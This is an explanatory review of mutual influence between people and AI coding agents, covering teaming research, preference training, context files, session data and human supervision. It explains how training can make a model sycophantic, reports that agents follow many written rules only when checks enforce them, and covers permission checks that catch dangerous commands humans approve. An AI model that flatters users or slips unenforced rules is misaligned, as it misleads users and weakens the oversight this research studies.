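# How People and Autonomous AI Agents Shape Each Other's Behaviour When They Work Together

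## What does it mean for people and AI agents to influence each other?

In research on people who work with artificial intelligence (AI), bi-directionality means that people's choices change how an AI agent behaves, and the agent's behaviour changes how people behave. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. A program that takes a fault report, finds the faulty code, rewrites it, runs the tests and submits the result for approval is clearly an agent, while one that answers a single question and stops barely qualifies. Research on the subject comes from human factors (the study of how people and equipment function together), robotics, team psychology and machine learning, and these fields use different vocabulary.

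Suppose a developer spends six weeks working with a coding agent on the software behind an online shop. In the first week she reads every line the agent writes and approves each command before it runs. The agent keeps rewriting files she did not want touched, so she writes standing instructions, loaded at the start of every session, telling it to leave the billing code alone, add a test for each repair and keep changes small. Its changes get smaller, and she sends fewer of them back. By the fourth week she divides jobs into pieces of the size the agent handles well, no longer approves each command, and skims the code if the tests pass. Her instructions changed the agent's behaviour, and its run of acceptable work changed how she plans and how closely she checks, though she never decided to make most of those changes.

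*Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) places the shift from tool use towards something like collaboration roughly where an agent looks up the background to a problem, edits several files, updates the tests and proposes a pull request (a package of changes for someone else to review).

### Teams and interdependence

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more agents whose actions towards a common goal are interdependent, meaning that the result of one member's action depends on what another member does. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) classifies interdependence using categories from the psychology of human teams. Interdependence is "pooled" when the developer and the agent repair separate faults and their repairs add up. It is "sequential" when the agent must finish a change before she can review it, "reciprocal" when the two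 pass a draft back and forth, and "intensive" when all the members work on a problem as a unit.

Hughes and Habli sorted 54 experiments from 53 papers on human-AI teaming by this classification, and by features such as who leads and who talks to whom. They found no pooled set-ups and a fairly even split among the other categories. The largest cluster, with 18 studies (34%), was "AI assistant" teams, in which the AI typically recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. The recommendation can influence the person, but the person's decision need not change what the AI does next. A good part of the experimental work described as teaming is therefore mainly about how AI influences people.

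### Effects of design and effects of use

Lawless (2024), in *Bidirectional Human-AI/Machine Collaborative and Autonomous Teams*, describes bi-directionality as "a state of interdependence" and adds that it requires an understanding of the design and operational effects that people and agents have on each other. This description conflates the state with knowledge of it. The developer was in that state for weeks without giving it much thought, so it is better to use "bi-directionality" only for the state.

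Design influence takes hold before use, through training data, feedback, objectives, roles and default settings. Operational influence arises during use, through instructions, corrections, approvals and habits. With two directions and two points of entry there are four combinations:

| | Design influence | Operational influence |
|---|---|---|
| Person to agent | Engineers reward the agent in training for running the tests before it submits a change | The developer rejects a change and adds a line to her standing instructions |
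| Agent to person | The agent's default setting asks for approval only before risky commands, so the developer sees only those | After weeks of sound changes, the developer reads them less closely |

The cell for design influence from agent to person covers defaults that people chose but that affect the user through the agent, often without her knowing that anyone chose them. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent whose developers instructed it, before any staff used it, to adopt a friendly, social persona so that staff would engage with it as a teammate and not merely as a tool.

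Timescale matters as much as direction. Within one exchange, the developer rejects a change, the agent revises it, and the revision prompts her to ask for something slightly different. These effects need not outlast the session. Over repeated sessions, lasting effects accumulate in her page of instructions, the agent's stored notes and her own habits, while the underlying model may stay unchanged. Over months or years, the agent's maker may train a new model on records of such corrections, and firms may change whom they hire and what they expect a programmer to know. Evidence from one timescale does not automatically apply to another. Qadri and colleagues point out that most experiments on AI teammates run for a single session, often with strangers brought together for the study. Such experiments can show how someone reacts to an agent's mistake, but not what she stops checking after weeks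 of working with it.

The line between bi-directional influence and the one-way use of a tool is somewhat blurred, because tools have always changed the people who use them. Qadri and colleagues, for example, cite research on how word processors altered the autonomy and standing of women in offices. But a word processor carries out commands in the same way however its user reacts, whereas the agent's choice of actions changes in response to the developer's corrections.

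Bi-directionality also differs from feedback loops and mutual adaptation. A feedback loop is one possible result of bi-directionality, in which a change in people alters the AI and the altered AI changes people again. The developer and the agent can influence each other without creating such a cycle. Mutual adaptation means that both sides change in response to each other over repeated interaction. A single exchange can involve influence in both directions without leading to adaptation, and any adaptation that does occur may make the joint work worse.

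### From supervisory control to a two-way view

For much of the history of automation, engineers worked with a model called supervisory control, in which a person sets a goal for an automatic system, watches it, and takes over when something goes wrong. The practical questions were how well the person could steer and how long she could stay alert. Human-agent teaming added demands on the machine. In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues listed ten challenges for making automation a "team player". According to *Hitting the Books*, an extract from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's book *Human-Centered AI*, these included making machines predictable, controllable and able to negotiate goals with people. Klein's group also meant the list as a warning about technology that disrupts coordination. Later researchers on human-agent teams held that an agent should be able to direct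 others as well as take direction, which is already close to a two-way view of influence.

Lawless began using the term "bi-directionality" after a 2017 edited book concluded that trust runs in both directions between people and machines. He describes that result as startling and credits it with much of his later research. *Bi-directionality in Human-AI Collaborative Systems* (2025), which he edited with Ranjeev Mittu and Donald Sofge of the US Naval Research Laboratory and Marco Brambilla of the Politecnico di Milano, gathers work under the term. Several chapters deal with explaining what an AI system has done. Others cover certification, agents that help people stop procrastinating, and replacing people with simulated people in tests. Given this variety, the term currently describes a problem more than a worked-out theory.

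A second line of research uses nearly the same word for a different question. In AI research, alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend or value. In *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should treat alignment as a changing relationship with two sides. One side is fitting AI to people, and the other, "aligning humans to AI", is helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI systems. Since this includes criticising AI systems, the phrase does not mean that people should defer to them.

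The framework rests on a review of 411 papers. The longer version, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), reports that the team selected them from 34,213 publications and that 13 researchers coded them. They grouped the papers under four questions: which values people want in AI and how they specify them; how developers build those values in; how people learn to perceive, explain and criticise AI; and how people and societies change their behaviour in response. They found little research on teaching people general skills for using AI, or on working with AI of equal or greater ability. Most studies of collaboration assumed that the assistant was less capable than its user. That assumption is now dated, because the papers were published between January 2019 and January 2024, before coding agents came into wide use.

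Lawless studies how members of one team depend on each other. Shen and colleagues consider whole societies, including people who never use AI but are affected by it, and their goal is a better fit between people and AI. In their terms, the developer's corrections are part of fitting AI to people, and a course on the agent's typical errors would be part of fitting people to AI. Her drift into skimming is bi-directional influence in Lawless's sense, whether or not it improves the fit. Lawless's neutral sense is more useful for describing what happens between a person and an agent.

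### Lawless's entropy trade-off

Lawless also offers a quantitative account of interdependence. It starts from entropy, which in thermodynamics measures energy that a system can no longer turn into useful work. A team, on this account, has a limited supply of available energy. Some of it goes into structure: settling who does what, absorbing a newcomer, quarrelling, carrying members who duplicate each other. Lawless labels this cost structural entropy production, SEP. What remains can go into the team's output, which at its highest he labels maximum entropy production, MEP. He relates the two as

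SEP × MEP ≥ C

where C is a constant to which he assigns no value.

In *Interdependent Autonomous Human–Machine Systems*, Lawless (2022) reasons that if two parties A and B act independently, their joint entropy is the sum of their separate entropies, S(A,B) = S(A) + S(B). Members of a team constrain each other, so their joint entropy can be smaller, S(A,B) ≤ S(A) + S(B). As the team comes to act as one unit, the number of ways it can vary falls towards one, so the logarithm of that number falls towards zero, and structural entropy falls with it. *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams* applies the same limit to a perfect team of people and machines, which wastes nothing on its structure and can devote everything to the task.

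The inequality does not support that conclusion by itself, because it only sets a minimum for the product of the two quantities, and a quarrelsome team with high output easily meets it. The idea that quarrels reduce output comes from a separate assumption that the energy supply is limited. If SEP reached zero, the product would be zero for any finite output, which violates the inequality for every positive C. The 2022 version replaces the quantities with uncertainties, C ≈ ΔSEP·ΔMEP, modelled on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Taken literally, this limits how precisely anyone can know a team's structure and its output at the same time. It does not link a leaner structure to a larger output, although Lawless also reads it that way.

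Still, the account makes the testable prediction that teams are less productive when members duplicate each other's work. *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams (A-HMTs)* counts this as the theory's first successful prediction. The main support comes from large organisations. Lawless (2019), in *The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams*, reports that in 2017 Exxon produced about as much oil as the Chinese company Sinopec with roughly one-eighth of the employees. Among the top oil firms, he found less redundancy in those from freer countries. He also found that freer nations have smaller militaries. But a company's headcount also reflects state ownership, wage levels and the range of businesses it runs, and the size of an army does not measure how well it fights.

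The 2022 paper compares 15 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, including Israel. Countries with a higher score on the UN's Human Development Index, which Lawless uses as a measure of education, tended to rank better for patents (r = −0.81; the sign is negative because rank 1 is best). So did freer countries (r = −0.60). The index also counts income and life expectancy, so the first result may reflect wealth as much as schooling. Lawless used population as a stand-in for redundancy, which made it the test closest to the theory's central claim. It was the only one of the three where the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (r = 0.28).

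Among US Air Force pilots, the amount of training in combat manoeuvres predicted who won in the air, but classroom exam scores did not. These pilots flew single-seat jets, so they are an awkward sample for testing a theory of teams. Lawless also compared two citizens' boards that advised on nuclear waste clean-up. The board that decided by majority vote pressed for faster work and its members got on well, while the board that sought consensus suffered from personal attacks. With only one board of each kind, other differences between the sites could explain the contrast.

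None of this work is an experiment on people and AI agents. Lawless and Moskowitz (2025), in *An Entropy Approach to Interdependent Human–Machine Teams*, note a view that interdependence in human teams is too hard to manipulate in the laboratory, citing a 1998 handbook chapter. Hughes and Habli's catalogue suggests this is less of an obstacle, since experimenters already run tasks with sequential, reciprocal and intensive dependence. A direct test could randomly assign developers to work with one agent, or with two agents in the same role, and compare the time they spend on coordination with the quality of the finished code. The result is hard to predict because a second agent that repeats the first one's review is redundant in Lawless's terms but may also catch an error that everybody else missed. Until someone runs such a test, the trade-off remains a hypothesis about human-machine teams,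 though its basic idea that coordination takes effort is sensible and does not depend on the physics.

### Teammate or tool?

Researchers disagree about whether an AI agent counts as a member of the team. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces this dispute to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider saw computers as cooperative partners and Douglas Engelbart saw them as instruments that extend human intellect under human control. Shneiderman is now the best-known advocate of Engelbart's view, and prefers the word "supertool".

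Shneiderman's (2021) strongest argument is that people should steer AI and keep responsibility for what it does. He calls the image of a human hand shaking a robot hand archaic. *Hitting the Books* adds that designers may be unable to deliver the appealing prospect of a perfect teammate, and that users may end up deceived. Sarkar (2023) objects to talk of "collaboration" with AI because, he argues, it takes credit away from the people whose labour went into the system, many of them poorly placed workers in the Global South.

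The case for calling AI agents "teammates" rests on what they now do. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) argues that the view of technology as a tool "needs a refresh", because agents call for new ways to delegate work and share responsibility. Unlike a tool that waits for its user, the office agent that Qadri and colleagues studied followed team chats, filed bugs and scheduled meetings unasked. It had its own account and ran in more than 20 teams at a large technology company for five months. These teams had to work out what the agent was allowed to interrupt, whom it could message and what it could read.

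Qadri and colleagues report on interviews with 17 users of an AI agent, from 11 teams at one company. Users said that the agent misread unwritten rules of teamwork. They disagreed about what it was, and many wanted it to gain more freedom to act only as it earned trust. The paper calls the agent a "teammate" without implying personhood, and proposes treating such agents as a new kind of non-human actor in an organisation. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but a separate group of researchers ran the interviews and the analysis.

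The evidence on responsibility only partly supports Shneiderman's argument. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers delayed or avoided using capable systems when they could not establish who would answer for the result. One remarked that with a collaborator "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Yet the same group found it productive to treat AI as a teammate in brainstorming and early design, where nothing is final. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people's judgements concentrated responsibility on the human partner of an AI rather than diluting it. Across four studies, 1,801 participants judged a harmful mistake for which two partners shared responsibility ambiguously. They held the human more responsible when the partner was an AI than when it was another person, even though the scenario gave no reason to blame either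 partner. The paper presents this as a benefit, but it could leave the developer blamed for an error she had little chance of catching.

The label also settles less than the dispute suggests. Rules and roles determine who is responsible, so the developer can be fully answerable for the code, as Shneiderman wants, even though the result depends on what both she and the agent do. Some writers have therefore tried to avoid choosing between the labels. Bruni et al., who build such systems, found the debate "quite sterile" in practice and suggest "sidekick" instead. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes that people act as handlers, who regard an AI system as a partner, help repair and retrain it, and remain in charge and responsible throughout. It does not claim that the system really is a collaborator, only that handlers should see it as one, and it concedes that institutions would have to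 train people to form such a bond and still give the system up when necessary.

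## How do people shape an agent through its design and its daily use?

An agent's maker shapes it mainly by changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it responds to any text. Its users shape it by changing the context, the text the model reads before choosing each action: the request, standing instructions, files, and the results of earlier steps. A change to the weights reaches everyone who uses that model and is hard to reverse. A developer's rule about leaving the billing code alone affects only the sessions that load it, and she can delete it in seconds.

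### From comparisons to a reward

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. It can then produce many answers to the same request, some much better than others, and its developer has to make the better ones more likely. One widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers because most find it easier to pick the better of two than to write an ideal one.

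The model writes two answers, A and B, to one request, and a rater picks the one he prefers. Engineers collect a large number of these choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a request and an answer and produces a single number r, the reward. They adjust it until its numbers reproduce the raters' choices as closely as possible through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

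P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same number to every reward doesn't change it.

The engineers then train the original model to write answers that earn a high reward. If they did only this, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so they also charge it for moving away from its starting point. Training looks for the highest value of

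average reward − β × distance from the original model

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new model gives. The number β sets the size of the penalty for distance, so a small β lets the model change more.

A policy is the rule that gives each possible answer its probability. The policy with the highest score is

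new policy(answer) = original policy(answer) × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With only two possible answers, the derivation is short. Let p be the new probability of A and p₀ the old one. The score is highest where its derivative with respect to p is zero, which happens when

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + (rA − rB)/β

Training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((rA − rB)/β).

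Suppose that one answer is more agreeable than the other and that raters choose it 60% of the time. The reward model reproduces this split if the gap in reward is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(4.05), which is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the trained one gives the agreeable answer about 98% of the time. The result depends heavily on β:

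| Raters who choose A | Model's use of A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split. At lower values it almost always gives the answer the majority preferred, even though 40% of the choices favoured the blunter answer and no rater asked for the majority preference to be amplified. This is one way training can produce sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts warrant.

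The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model is exactly right about both, and that training reaches the best possible policy. In practice, reward models make errors, engineers often stop training early, and makers combine human comparisons with other signals, such as whether a coding agent's changes pass tests. The value of β also means little by itself, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

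The formula also doesn't show whether raters disagree with each other. A 60% split gives a reward gap of 0.405 whether every rater slightly prefers the agreeable answer and sometimes picks the other, or six raters in ten always want the agreeable answer and four in ten never do. In the second case, a maker might do better to offer two styles.

People may also misperceive what they compare. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes how Ethayarajh and colleagues started from a finding in behavioural economics that people overestimate extreme, rare outcomes and underestimate common ones. Because this distortion is systematic, the researchers could build it into training. Their "humanline" method made training on a fixed set of data about as effective as generating new data throughout, which is more expensive.

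### People who know that they are training an AI

Preference training assumes that a person's choices reflect their preferences, but someone who knows that a machine will learn from their choices may choose in order to teach it. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) describe Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to make racist, sexist and antisemitic remarks, and the account was offline within 16 hours of its launch in 2016.

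Tay's users were making mischief. To find out whether people with no such aim also change their behaviour, the three researchers used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the split, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down offers of less than about 30% of the total.

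In the first experiment, 213 people recruited online each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI that they would face in a later session, and these participants saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. The researchers told the other 103 nothing about training. The participants who were told about the training rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the others did (t = 2.62, p = 0.01), a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The groups did not differ on offers of $4 to $6.

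These trainers might have been teaching the AI to make them better offers later. To test this, the second experiment compared three groups: 127 people training an AI they would meet again, 107 training one that only other participants would meet, and 101 controls. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the controls did (t = 4.67 and t = 4.99, or roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations), and they did not detectably differ from each other (p = 0.69). They also accepted somewhat fewer fair offers, mostly because they rejected more offers of $4. In both experiments, people treated offers from an AI the same as offers from a person.

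Participants sacrificed little money, because their bonus was 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round. Refusing $3 therefore cost them at most 15 cents. Earlier research on the game found that people accept more unfair offers as the stakes rise, and the same could happen here. The researchers also didn't tell participants how the AI would learn from them.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments with this game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU. People again gave up money to teach the AI fairness, whether or not they stood to gain from it. The new finding was that participants who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers when they played a second time, even after the researchers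 had told them that their responses would no longer train anything. Participants therefore changed the data an AI would learn from, and training it changed how they themselves played.

Their reason for doing it is less clear. One possibility in the 2023 paper is that people train an AI to be fair in the hope that others will do the same for them. But according to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, the results were very similar in a version where nobody in the study would ever meet the trained AI. That counts against this explanation. Kool gave WashU a more modest one, that being told about training may just bring out people's ordinary urge to refuse a bad offer, without much thought about the consequences.

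The follow-up, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, addressed this by reversing the AI's role. In its three experiments, participants trained an AI to respond to offers that they or other people would later make to it. Maximising earnings now conflicted with fairness, because someone who wanted the most money should accept low offers, both to collect the cash and to produce an AI that would accept low offers in the next session. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers conclude that trainers rely more on intuition than on calculation. The result is evidence that participants were not trying to maximise their earnings, but it is weaker evidence that they were not deliberating, because someone who had thought hard and cared about fairness would have made the same choices.

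These effects might matter little for commercial products if people rarely think about the training data they supply. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants choose whether to contribute their data and whether to read about how an AI would use it. Most agreed to contribute, and most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading played like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a longer explanation led to about the same reading times and the same change in behaviour as a short one. Because participants chose whether to read, part of the difference between readers and non-readers may come from the kind of people who read such notices.

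This implies that most of the feedback an AI company gets from ordinary users probably comes from people acting as they usually do, and some from people trying to teach the model. Professional raters always know what their choices are for, so they may be closer to the second group, although nobody in these studies was a professional rater or compared answers from a language model. If teaching moved a pool of raters from an even split to 60% in favour of one answer, then under the idealised calculation with β = 0.1, the model would go from 50% to 98%. The economics working paper *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* extends the concern to the books, pictures and other works that models learn from, since people's strategic behaviour can also affect what ends up in a dataset.

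### Changing what the agent reads

During ordinary use, a model's weights stay as they were when its maker released it. The agent's behaviour still changes, because the model calculates the probability of each next action from the weights and the context together:

P(next action | context, weights)

The program that runs the model, called a harness, puts the context together. It starts with the maker's general instructions, then adds the developer's page of standing instructions and her request. The model responds with an action, such as a command to open a file. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, repeating this until the job is done. Any text added to the context can affect every later step, so one line about which testing tool the project uses may change dozens of commands.

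Instructions, files, corrections and stored memory all work in this way and differ mostly in how long they last. If the developer tells the agent to use the existing date library, her remark stays in the session record and influences later edits, but the next session starts without it. It may be lost sooner, because some harnesses save room by replacing the earlier part of a long session with a summary, which can leave out a correction. To make the correction last, she can add it to her standing instructions, or the agent can save it as a note that the harness loads next time. The agent then appears to have learned something, though its weights haven't changed. If the note is wrong, it will keep misleading the agent until someone removes it.

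Even if the maker later trains a new model on such corrections, the developer's remark about the date library would be one example among many and might not visibly change how that model handles her project. So a user can control an agent's context much more quickly and precisely than she can influence its weights.

Text can influence an agent only if it gets into the context. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou of open-source projects with written rules about contributions from AI. Without a reminder, agents opened the file containing the rules in only 12 of 347 runs. Text that the model does read makes an action more or less likely but doesn't guarantee it. The same paper reports on ContextCov, a tool that converts written rules into automatic checks outside the model. Agents complied with 67.0% of rules when these appeared only in the prompt, and with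 88.3% when the checks were in place. A developer who must prevent changes to the billing code should therefore block access to it as well as write the rule.

Standing instructions also go out of date. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that files and plans can stay in an agent's context after their meaning for the work has changed. The billing rule made sense while the developer was repairing other parts of the shop. If her next job is to add a new payment method, the rule will either block the work or get her used to overriding it. The paper also cites research showing that people give AI models infrequent and low-quality feedback, so an outdated rule may stay in place for some time.

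### Do standing instructions improve the work?

Makers of coding agents recommend that each project include a context file, often named AGENTS.md, which describes the code and explains how to work on it. More than 60,000 public projects had one by early 2026. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They gave four coding agents 300 repair tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written context files. The agents worked without a context file, with an AI-generated one, or, on the 138 tasks, with the developers' own.

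Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). The generated files increased the cost of a task by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second, and the developers' files increased it by up to 19%.

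The agents generally followed the instructions in the context files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. With a context file, they ran more tests, searched more and read more files. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also produced 14% to 22% more reasoning text with generated files, possibly because extra instructions make a task harder. The extra activity cost money but rarely changed whether the repair worked. Nearly all the files from some models described how the project was organised, but these descriptions did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

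People can steer how an agent works fairly easily and still not get better results. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and writing down only what the agent could not find elsewhere in the project, such as an unusual convention. That advice fits their data, but they measured success by whether the finished code passed a set of tests. Someone who writes "keep changes small" or "leave the billing code alone" wants something that such tests may not detect, and the finding that agents follow instructions suggests she can get it. All the tasks were in Python, which models already handle well, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

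Other evaluations partly disagree. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no gain in correctness from general style guides and architectural notes in three Python projects, though the sample was too small to exclude a gain of less than about 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the notes did make agents needlessly run a project's entire set of tests less often, so a file may sometimes save more time and money than it uses. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* lists one evaluation in which such files improved success and another in which they reduced running time and the amount of text the agent produced. Whether a file saves time and money thus seems to depend on what it contains and how the agent receives it. There is less reason to expect a general description of the project to make an agent's code more correct.

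### Who decides what in a coding session?

Besides giving standing instructions, users choose the task, judge the results and say what should happen next. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines this in about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read the transcripts, listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run.

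In sessions with Claude, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had around four rounds of prompt and response, and Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average. It took about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. The percentages of decisions don't measure how often people check or approve the agent's actions.

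The model also rated each user's expertise in the task, from novice to expert, based more on knowledge of the subject than on programming ability. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert because she knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices when it gets an unusual case wrong. A senior engineer asking his first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

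A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of that gap reflects other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up in expertise was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

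Success followed a similar pattern, though most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices achieved at least partial success in 77% of sessions, and the other users did so in 91% to 92%. These comparisons match sessions on the kind and subject of the work, its value, the month and whether the user had a software-related job.

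Experts also did better than novices when something went wrong, for example when a test failed or the user became frustrated. In these cases, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions with no code written, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7% of theirs. Anthropic suggests that expertise helps partly because it lets users steer the agent back on course. That seems plausible, and it is consistent with what Gloaguen and colleagues found about context files: an agent can read the code for itself, but it cannot look up which reconciliation rules the accountant's firm applies unless someone has written them down.

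However, a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and the two ratings share some of their evidence. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify, and one sign of success was that tests passed. A user who asks the agent to run the tests can score higher on both, even if the code is no better than anyone else's. Another sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. A competent person may receive many corrections in a session that goes badly, and so look like a novice. The model's ratings agree reasonably well with independent records on simpler matters. For example, more than 90% of the sessions it labelled as creating or changing code did show changes to code. But this agreement does not show whether the expertise rating is independent of how the session went.

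The data are also observational. Nobody assigned experts and novices to the same tasks, and sessions that match on subject and estimated value can still differ in difficulty. Experts may be better at recognising which jobs the agent can do, which is a different skill from guiding it through a hard job. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code, and it excluded sessions that run without a person present, which make up a substantial share of activity.

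The comparison between occupations avoids some of the overlap, because the model inferred a user's job from clues such as file names, vocabulary and project background. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Managers did slightly better than software professionals. Anthropic says this may be because managing people is good practice for directing an agent, or because managers are more likely to tell Claude when they have got what they asked for, which the study counted as evidence of success.

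## How does working with an agent change the way people supervise it?

By her fourth week with a coding agent, a developer had stopped approving each command and reading every line. Whether that was a mistake depends on how well her trust matched the agent's reliability. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the other party's reliability on the task at hand. Overreliance means accepting an agent's wrong output or action when the person could have caught the error. Complacency, a habit that often leads to overreliance, means watching a system less closely than its error rate and the seriousness of its errors justify.

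### Earlier research on automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a job because they think people do it badly, then assign a person to check the machine's work. She cited vigilance experiments in which even motivated people could not watch a display for more than about half an hour without losing attention when very little happened on it. Monitoring also gives people little practice at the job they may have to take over. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) connects this argument with later findings that reliable automation encourages people to monitor it less and leaves them less able to tell what it is doing.

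John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that designers should try to make trust accurate, which sometimes means lowering it. Even trust that is right on average can be too coarse. If the developer trusts the agent equally with date formats and billing, she will check one too much and the other too little. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and concluded that it occurs mainly when other tasks compete for the supervisor's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. A developer who answers an agent's requests while writing something else divides her attention in much the same way.

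### Why a run of correct actions reduces checking

Looking at an action before approving it is worth the time if

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the action is harmful, d the probability that she notices the harm if she looks, L the time a harmful action would cost her, and c the time the look takes. She has to estimate p from experience. A simple estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, gives 1/(n + 2) after n actions with no known failure, which is about 8% after ten actions and 1% after 100. Suppose a look takes ten seconds and catches half of all harmful actions. If a harmful action costs an hour, looking stops being worthwhile after about 180 clean actions. If it costs an eight-hour day, that point comes after about 1,440.

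So it is sensible for her to check somewhat less, particularly when she can easily undo an action. But the estimate can mislead her because it treats all actions alike, and a hundred harmless edits to text files are poor evidence that the agent's first command to a live database will be safe. It also counts every action as clean unless she noticed a fault. As she checks less carefully, she notices fewer faults, so the agent's record seems to improve.

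Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects and remained highly confident, sometimes because they ran only generic checks and sometimes because they misread evidence of the defect. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

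Surveys of software practitioners fit this account. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 of them how they handle an agent's permission requests. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and 31.8% said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably. Another cause is approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Salerno and colleagues warn that toolmakers should not treat repeated clicks on "allow" as a lasting preference, because the user may be tired or in a hurry.

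### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of how well people review permission requests. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the request did not run anything dangerous.

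The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands past the automated check in its "auto mode", in which a model screens proposed actions and blocks those it classes as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people rejected only six that the check had allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

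| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

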